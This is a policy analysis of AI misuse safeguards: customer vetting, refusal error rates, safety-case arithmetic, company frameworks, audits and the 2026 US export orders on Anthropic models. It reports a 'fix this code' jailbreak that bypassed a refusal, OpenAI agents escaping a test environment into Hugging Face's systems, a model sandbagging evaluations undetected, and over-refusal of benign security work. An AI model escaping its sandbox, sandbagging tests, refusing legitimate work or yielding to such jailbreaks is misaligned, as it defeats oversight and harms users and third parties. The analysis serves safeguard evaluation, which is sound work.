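Both testers found that Astra let through far fewer harmful requests but refused more benign ones. In SecureBio's test, false acceptances fell by half and false rejections rose almost fivefold. At a false rejection rate of 4.7%, a biologist who asks 20 questions a day would have about one refused, although her questions may be easier to classify than those in the test.

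The two testers' failure rates on harmful requests differ greatly, even though OpenAI tested the model alone and SecureBio tested it with safeguards. They used different requests and probably judged failures by different standards. SecureBio has also pointed out that the answers it counts as failures can vary widely in risk. Neither 17.1% nor 0.2% is the true failure rate of Astra's biology safeguards, because they have no single failure rate.

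Anthropic's figures have the same problem with denominators. It charges customers for blocked requests only when the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. That is far lower than SecureBio's 4.7%, but if most traffic has nothing to do with a dangerous subject, a classifier can meet this limit and still block a large share of legitimate virology. Anthropic also says biology switches on Fable 5 fell by 85%, but doesn't give the rate that remains. Developers should report false rejections separately for people whose work is closest to the dangerous subjects.

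OpenAI came closer to this with a test of defensive security work. It compared how many tasks Astra completed with its ordinary safeguards and with the looser settings of Daybreak Blue, the lower tier for vetted defenders. With the looser settings, Astra completed 92% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks, up from 2.4%, and 76.9% of red-teaming tasks, up from 7.4%. It still completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests that OpenAI reserves for its upper tier.

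On these numbers, the Blue settings separate the two kinds of work quite well. Some of the remaining failures may be tasks that Astra attempted but couldn't do, rather than refusals. But Blue members still couldn't use these settings on Astra in November, so the ordinary figures applied to a vetted defender who chose that model. The test also can't show whether the people in the Blue tier belong there.

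### Little public testing of vetting

Developers publish far less evidence about their customer checks than about their models. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, notes that current evaluations focus largely on the model and leave out parts of the system such as access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends reporting results for each major way of offering a model, because a model's safeguards may differ by access tier and platform. It also recommends shared benchmarks and reporting false-positive rates on benign requests.

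The Astra system card, for example, reports refusal rates to a tenth of a percentage point, some with confidence intervals. Its passages on trusted access and on action against suspicious accounts describe procedures but give no error rates. AISI's principles don't require this imbalance, since they list access safeguards alongside the other safeguards.

The most likely explanation is that testing a model with prompts is easier than testing the checks on applicants. A program can send a model 10,000 prompts overnight, while a convincing false applicant needs documents, a business history and perhaps months of waiting. Companies may also fear that publishing the results would show fraudsters where to apply. They could avoid most of that risk by publishing how often false applicants succeed and keeping the successful methods private, as OpenAI already does with jailbreaks.

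Other fields have tested their customer checks by posing as customers. Findley and colleagues used random assignment in their bank experiment to compare how banks treated suspicious and harmless companies. A count of refusals alone would have given a high score to a bank that refuses everyone.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, went further and tried to obtain the dangerous goods. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and, within a month, got a genuine licence to buy radioactive material without a visit from the regulator. In a later test, published in 2016, investigators applied for licences for three fictitious companies and obtained one. Three attempts are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate, but the one success showed that the check could fail, and the investigators could explain exactly how.

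The best-known test of DNA suppliers covers the whole process of screening an order. In 2023, MIT researchers, with FBI approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Suppliers are supposed to check both the sequence and the customer, so a good check of either kind might have stopped the order. But the disguise was aimed at the sequence check, so the test is weaker evidence about how well suppliers check customers.

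### Undercover applicants and audited files

An AI developer could run a similar test on its own programme by recruiting people to apply under invented circumstances, without telling the staff who review applications. Some would imitate careless fraudsters, and others would imitate skilled ones with a registered company, a website and certified employees. Using forged passports might be illegal even in a test, so most testers should use their own documents and lie only about their business, or the developer should first arrange the forgeries with the authorities and its identity-checking supplier.

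The test should also include honest applicants with unusual documents, such as an independent researcher who has just changed her name. The developer could then measure how often the check wrongly rejects people, which it can't do by testing only fraudulent applicants.

A small test cannot show that a safeguard is highly reliable. If a developer sends 30 fraudulent applications and refuses them all, the true acceptance rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 refusals in a row. The skilled group is expensive to prepare, so it may be better to report how much time and money its testers needed to get in than to estimate a rate. If a tester got into the offensive tier after spending 13 months and $60,000, for example, the developer would learn a lot about which attackers the check can deter.

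An audit of approved files is cheaper. The auditor picks approved applications at random and rechecks each claim at its source, for example by phoning the client who supposedly gave a reference. If 3 files out of 100 turn out to be false, the rate of false files among all approved customers is probably between 0.6% and 8.5%. The auditor should also sample refused files. An audit can't identify a customer who has genuine documents but bad intentions.

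If people decide which tier each applicant enters, the developer can have two reviewers judge the same 100 applications separately. If they disagree on 15, at least one of them is wrong each time, so at least 15 of the 200 decisions are mistaken. The number may be higher, since both reviewers can make the same mistake. This method can't measure errors in fully automated checks of the kind OpenAI prefers, because software that applies fixed criteria will normally give the same result each time.

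### Staged misuse of approved accounts

Neither method tests what happens after approval. To test this, a developer could have a supervised team misuse approved accounts while the monitoring staff work as usual. One tester might act as a thief with a stolen key, and another as an employee who slowly moves from permitted to prohibited work. In a third exercise, the team could divide a prohibited project among several accounts. The testers would attack only the developer's own dummy networks, and in biology they would use harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests. A few senior people would know about the exercise so that they could stop it before the developer reported an innocent customer to the police.

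The main result would be the time to detection, together with how much the testers had obtained by then. The average time can mislead because it leaves out the worst failures, the exercises that were never detected. Suppose a developer runs ten 30-day exercises, and the monitoring staff detect seven of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 days, but miss the other three. The average for the seven detected exercises is 4.7 days, while the median over all ten is 6.5 days.

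Whether 6.5 days is acceptable depends on what the model can do in that time. Detection within 6.5 days might be fast enough to interrupt a biological project that needs months of laboratory work. But GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's simulated company network, so monitoring that takes 6.5 days would typically detect such an attack more than five days after it succeeded.

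## Judging whether the safeguards together are enough

A developer that knows how often its filter fails and how quickly its staff notice a stolen account still has to decide whether to release the model. One way to decide is to combine these results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, under which the argument applies only to "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for ordinary accounts therefore doesn't cover an access tier with looser filters.

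The simplest safety case is that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. The developer of a model like GPT-6 Astra can't make that argument, so it has to argue that the safeguards keep attackers from using the model's harmful capabilities.

### A safety case for an imaginary assistant

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through such an argument. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above a set threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. Three claims support it: that the assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm, that the safeguards and a plan for responding to new attacks keep that risk below the threshold, and that the developer keeps the safeguards in place.

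In the threat model, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience, less than $30,000, and no accomplices. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer then measures how many hours red-teamers need to get harmful requests answered. It tests account bans separately, since testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, a tester who would have been banned keeps working, but the developer adds the hours needed to get a new account to that tester's time. A second team estimates those hours by trying to get new accounts past the KYC check, and experts adjust the estimate to account for methods the team can't legally use.

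An "uplift model" turns these hours into expected harm per year:

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates R with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a safeguarded one. Experts estimate *p* for the first two, using tests of the model's capabilities for the second. The red team's results give the third:

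*p*(safeguarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

A novice using the unprotected assistant makes *Q* requests per hour, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* hours. Getting them past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) hours. This delay prevents harm if the novice gives up before working the extra hours.

Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, half of them give up after 100 hours and half after 500, and a success does $1 billion of damage. Also assume that without safeguards, the assistant gives each person a 1% chance of success for every 100 hours of work, and that evading the safeguards takes 300 hours.

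| Situation | Chance of success, 100 hours | Chance of success, 500 hours | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.1 | $100 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 5% | 0.6 | $600 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.2 | $200 million |

The assistant adds $100 million of expected damage per year with safeguards and $500 million without them. If the threshold is $150 million, the developer can release the assistant with safeguards. But if the red team had needed only 200 hours, the added damage would be $200 million, and the developer would have to improve the safeguards before release.

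Red-teamers continue testing after release, and may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a criminal would. If they find that the risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month was short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans.

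### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all six conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but a powerful assistant might lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't. If it raised the number of attempts in the example from 20 to 40, the safeguarded assistant would add $300 million of expected damage instead of $100 million.

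The assumption that harm takes weeks is even weaker. It fails for hacking, because GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network so quickly that a response that takes a month would come far too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do great harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open question. Their method therefore suits biological weapons better than hacking, the area where OpenAI and Anthropic have built their most elaborate access tiers.

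The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. In 2025 a developer could reasonably cite evidence that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra may never do this unprompted, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules. But a developer can't rely on the older evidence for a model with this ability.

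Finally, the threat model leaves out well-funded organised groups. These are the attackers most likely to pass vetting, so a safety case for an access tier needs a second threat model that includes them.

### When passing one check loosens another

Suppose users must pass an identity check to access a dangerous capability, a filter screens their requests, and staff monitor their accounts. Suppose also that each safeguard fails against 10% of attackers. If the failures are independent, the chance that an attacker gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

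Trusted access loosens the filter for anyone who passes verification, including an attacker whom the developer has accepted by mistake. If the filter fails 80% of the time for that attacker instead of 10%, the joint failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.8% (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1), even though the identity check and the monitoring are as good as before.

Errors at the identity check therefore matter more when a tier permits more. Halving the check's failure rate to 5% lowers the joint rate by 0.05 percentage points with the strict filter and by 0.4 points with the loose one. To bring the joint rate back to 0.1% with the loose filter, the developer would need a check that wrongly accepts only 1.25% of attackers. If the customer also has zero data retention, and monitoring misses half of all misuse as a result, the joint rate rises from 0.8% to 4%.

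This calculation assumes that people who fail the identity check get no access. In practice they usually keep an ordinary account, with the strict filter and monitoring. If the ordinary model is just as capable, 1% of attackers would succeed without any trusted-access programme. With the programme, the 90% who fail the check still succeed 1% of the time, and the 10% who pass succeed 8% of the time, so 1.7% of all attackers succeed. Giving defenders looser safeguards therefore raises attackers' success rate by 0.7 percentage points, which the developer can weigh against what the defenders achieve.

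Layers can also fail together because the same attackers beat all of them. If one attacker in ten can beat every layer and the other nine can beat none, each layer has a 10% failure rate, and so does the whole system. Multiplying the three rates would give 0.1%, which understates the danger a hundredfold. A developer can avoid this mistake by testing the layers in sequence, with the undercover applicants who get through vetting going on to attack the filter and the monitoring from their new accounts.

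### The standards companies set for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at the "High" level must have these safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level must also have them during development.

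For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI can meet this standard with "one or more" of three kinds of claim: that users can't get the harmful help out of the model, that monitoring catches them in time, and that the people with access won't misuse it. Vetting could therefore be enough by itself, and OpenAI comes close to relying on it alone for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for vetted biologists. The framework's suggested tests include counting the accounts red-teamers can create undetected and gradually widening access while staff watch for abuse. Neither test directly measures how often vetting accepts the wrong applicant.

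The framework gives no number for "sufficiently". A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse safeguards. For Critical models, the framework set no standard and told OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra neared the Critical level. It also reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

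On 1 September OpenAI stated more concretely that safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. This requirement still has no numerical limit. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough in the same announcement, so outsiders had little chance to debate the requirement before the company applied it.

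Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company reasoned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

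Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, including classifiers from which it can exempt trusted users. It expects to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

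None of the policy's four capability thresholds specifically covers customers who use Claude for hacking, which is surprising because Anthropic has three tiers of access for security work. Its usage policy and access rules still apply to these customers, but neither defines how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Both companies take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first establish that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, but it must then publish how this comparison affected its decision. This comparison is reasonable when the rival's model is freely available to the same attackers,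 but it is a poor reason to loosen safeguards if that model is slightly worse or harder to get.

In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve published company policies included conditions for halting deployment. Anthropic's was one of the nine, but the company has since changed its policy.

### Who decides, and what happens to disagreement

At both companies, executives make the final decision.

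| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reports on each covered model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints | Internal experts, with comments from other staff |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
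| Role of the board | May reverse a decision | Receives the report and staff comments; must approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals |
| Outside review | Optional | Required in some cases |

OpenAI documents the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The chief executive can also decide without the group. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a model, but the framework doesn't require it to disclose if the group advised against the release, so readers might not know that the company's own experts had disagreed.

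Anthropic has a better arrangement for recording disagreement, at least when it uses outside reviewers. The reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report. They publish any disagreement with its main claims, along with their view of what Anthropic removed from the public version. A review is compulsory only when a model can largely automate AI research, by Anthropic's definition, and the public report leaves out important information. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request one.

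But reviewers have 30 days to comment, and they may still be working when the board and the trust receive the report. Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. Customers could therefore have used an access tier for months before a reviewer's objection to it appears. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board's review.

### What outside auditors need

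*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety claims. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI in general. It calls for the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation as well as its models. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

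Auditors need access to the model, information about it, and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get too little of all three. Many can only send requests to the model and read its answers. They receive limited technical information, which they often can't verify, and they usually have days rather than weeks. AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had more time with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it received about three weeks before the public release.

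Developers worry that auditors will leak secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage both problems. Auditors can read sensitive documents on the company's premises and use accounts that expire, and one employee can coordinate their work. For deeper tests, software can let auditors examine a model's internal workings without giving them a copy of the weights.

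Some audits benefit more from extra queries and computing power than from deeper access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the answer to one input as the answer to another. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently.

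None of these simulations involved customer checks, but the same question applies to those checks. An auditor who wants to know whether OpenAI's Daybreak programme accepts the wrong people needs application files, refusal decisions and records of investigations, and has little use for the model's weights. That makes trade secrets a weaker reason to refuse such an audit than privacy, since the files contain passports and client contracts. To protect that information, auditors should probably read a random sample on site and take no copies.

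Companies can still set narrow terms for outside investigations. During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. No customer had misused the model, but an investigation on these terms would be just as inadequate if one had.

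Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of an access tier should lapse when the developer adds a new model to the tier or loosens the tier's filter. For example, an audit of GPT-6 Astra's refusals would have been a poor guide to those of the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Estimating catastrophes that have never happened

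One serious objection is that tests can't measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Nobody has caused a pandemic with an AI model, so there is no record to help estimate how many people will try or how many will succeed. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts, a developer would need about three million attempts without a failure. Even then, real attackers may use methods that none of the testers tried. The uplift model multiplies several guesses together, and its precise-looking result could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

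Developers and researchers concede much of this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than no model. They also warn that overly cautious estimates raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

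Many decisions don't depend on the absolute risk. In the example with 20 attackers, the safeguards remove 80% of the added damage whether a successful attack costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Loosening the filter makes a wrongly accepted attacker eight times as likely to succeed, however many attackers apply. Comparisons like these can help a developer choose between two designs for an access tier, or decide whether to spend money on vetting or monitoring.

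An upper bound on the risk can be useful even without a precise estimate. If even pessimistic assumptions put the risk below the threshold, the developer can release the model with some confidence. If only optimistic assumptions do, it should wait or give fewer people access. Writing the assumptions down also lets others find the false ones, such as the assumption that an attack takes at least two weeks when the harm is hacking.

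This reply doesn't support a claim that the absolute risk of a pandemic is below some small number. A developer has to rely on judgement to make that claim, and it can adjust uncertain inputs until the estimate is low enough to permit the release it wants. It could guard against this by publishing the threshold before testing begins and asking experts with no stake in the release to estimate the inputs.

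## From company policy to legal obligation

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody else could hold the company to it. A legal duty would continue to bind a developer that had changed its mind. Governments have considered three such duties:

- Cloud providers would have to know who rents large amounts of computing power, because those customers may be training powerful models.
- Model developers would have to know who uses a dangerous capability of a finished model. Vetting of the kind OpenAI does for Daybreak would become compulsory.
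- Model developers would have to keep certain foreign users out, whatever those users wanted to do.

Suppose a security engineer at a Toronto hospital wants to test the hospital's network with an American model. She doesn't rent large computers, so a duty on cloud providers wouldn't affect her. Under a duty to vet users, she could get access by proving that she has this job and the hospital's permission, but a ban on foreign users would exclude her whatever she proved about her work.

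No American statute specifically imposes any of these duties, but a US government order banned foreign users from two models for 18 days in June 2026.

### Customer checks for rented computing power

In 2023, American cloud companies didn't have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy the chips could rent them instead. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing this gap with checks modelled on the ones banks use.

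The checks would apply above a threshold, measured in total computing operations. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate the total. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second complete about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the threshold were 10²⁵, the cloud company would have to verify the customer running this job, keep records, and report the customer to the government if the customer matched a high-risk profile. The customer could evade the threshold by splitting the job equally among four providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to work together, and they want the government to explain what antitrust law allows providers to share.

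They preferred checks to a ban on Chinese customers, partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. But their scheme covers training models, not using finished ones, so it could reveal that an unknown company is training a rival to GPT-6 Astra, but not that a thief is using Astra.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The Department hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order on which the reporting duty was based. The identity checks were based on an older order from Trump's first term, but they also remained a proposal.

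### The order against foreign users

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up voluntary vetting of finished models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licences for new models, but the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the power to control exports.

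On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

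According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including all American customers, although the order was aimed at foreigners.

Lutnick's letter cited national security and the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by telephone. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group would gain access to Mythos through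 the jailbreak, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this explanation comes from anonymous sources.

### "Fix this code"

The Amazon researchers had given Fable code with known flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues", but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches, which showed where the flaws were. Like "find vulnerabilities in my code", "fix this code" could come from a programmer or a thief.

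Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She agreed that the jailbreak was easy but argued that defenders need this kind of help. Within days, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had organised an open letter calling on the government to withdraw the controls, and about 100 security professionals had signed it. The signatories argued that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could review code for flaws in much the same way. Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

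Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no additional help, and withholding Fable prevented very little. Anthropic ran these tests itself and chose Moussouris as a reviewer, so this evidence is not fully independent. But Stamos also reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

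The government's best reply is that Fable has the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, so officials who learn of one weakness can't immediately know whether attackers could use it to reach the rest of those abilities. That might justify a short pause for testing, but it doesn't explain why the order applied only to foreigners, since an American criminal could use the prompt "fix this code" just as easily.

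The signatories wanted the government to make AI rules democratically, consult industry and academics, and enforce the rules openly. They also asked for "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's power to give this order is doubtful. Under export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export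 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would authorise Commerce to regulate remote access, which suggests that it lacked this power in June.

Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because foreign companies can copy the model's abilities through distillation. This argument is weakened because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover ordinary finished programs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

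Four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether other available models had the same capability, whether Anthropic was given a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

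### Customer lists the government approved

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable remained unavailable.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved each partner by name. OpenAI described the process more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. The administration reportedly wanted to let intelligence agencies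 identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model (TechSpot, 2026).

Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to help write standards for later models. It also trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the jailbreak and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against her first claim, but she was right about the second, since Anthropic admits the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

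OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, examined it further. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source calling the decision a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

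The official was right about the executive order, but OpenAI had just watched Commerce take a competitor's models off the market in one evening. As HSF Kramer argues, the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a company to stay out of the voluntary process.

### A foreign employee of an approved American company

Suppose a Canadian engineer works in Ohio for an American power company. She has a work visa, and she uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in the software that controls the grid.

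A duty to vet users would require Anthropic to check her employer and her work, and her citizenship would matter little. Under the June order, her access depended on her immigration status and, later, on her employer.

| User of Mythos 5 in the United States | Position from 12 June | Position from 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen at a listed company | Outside the ban, but lost access anyway | Access allowed |
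| Canadian with a work visa at a listed company | Banned | Access allowed |
| Canadian permanent resident at a listed company | Outside the ban, but lost access anyway | Access allowed |
| Canadian with a work visa at an unlisted company | Banned | Still banned |
| Canadian contractor at a listed company, employed by an unlisted one | Banned | Probably still banned |

The rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so checking passports would not have been enough to apply the ban correctly. The ban covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa but not a Canadian colleague with permanent residence.

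The employer would also have had to check for indirect use. If the power company's fault-reporting tool forwarded questions to Mythos, the engineer could have received Mythos's answers without logging in to Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to trace such connections, including those through automated agents and code-management tools.

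When Lutnick exempted listed organisations' foreign employees, he in effect replaced a test of nationality with a test of the employer. That was an improvement, because an employer such as a power company knows what its engineers do and can supervise them, whereas nationality is almost no guide to a person's intentions. The exemption would also have admitted an employee who secretly worked for a foreign intelligence service, but a ban on foreigners wouldn't stop that service from recruiting an American.

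A duty to exclude foreign users would be easier to defend if it applied only to particular countries or organisations. The export regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. Even a narrow duty would require developers to collect more personal data. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality.

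### The August framework and Congress

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, according to a White House official cited in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). But the administration kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

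Secrecy is easier to justify for the hacking tests than for the choice of customers. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners creates no such problem, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already publish entry conditions for their own programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria based on what a partner does. It also objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, and proposes independent assessors from federally funded research centres.

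On 3 August, five senators had asked for clearer rules. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls for a statutory framework and asks how companies can appeal, how officials will distinguish a minor jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and how they will avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no threat. The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though it may have risen for other reasons. They also gave a more direct example from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work.

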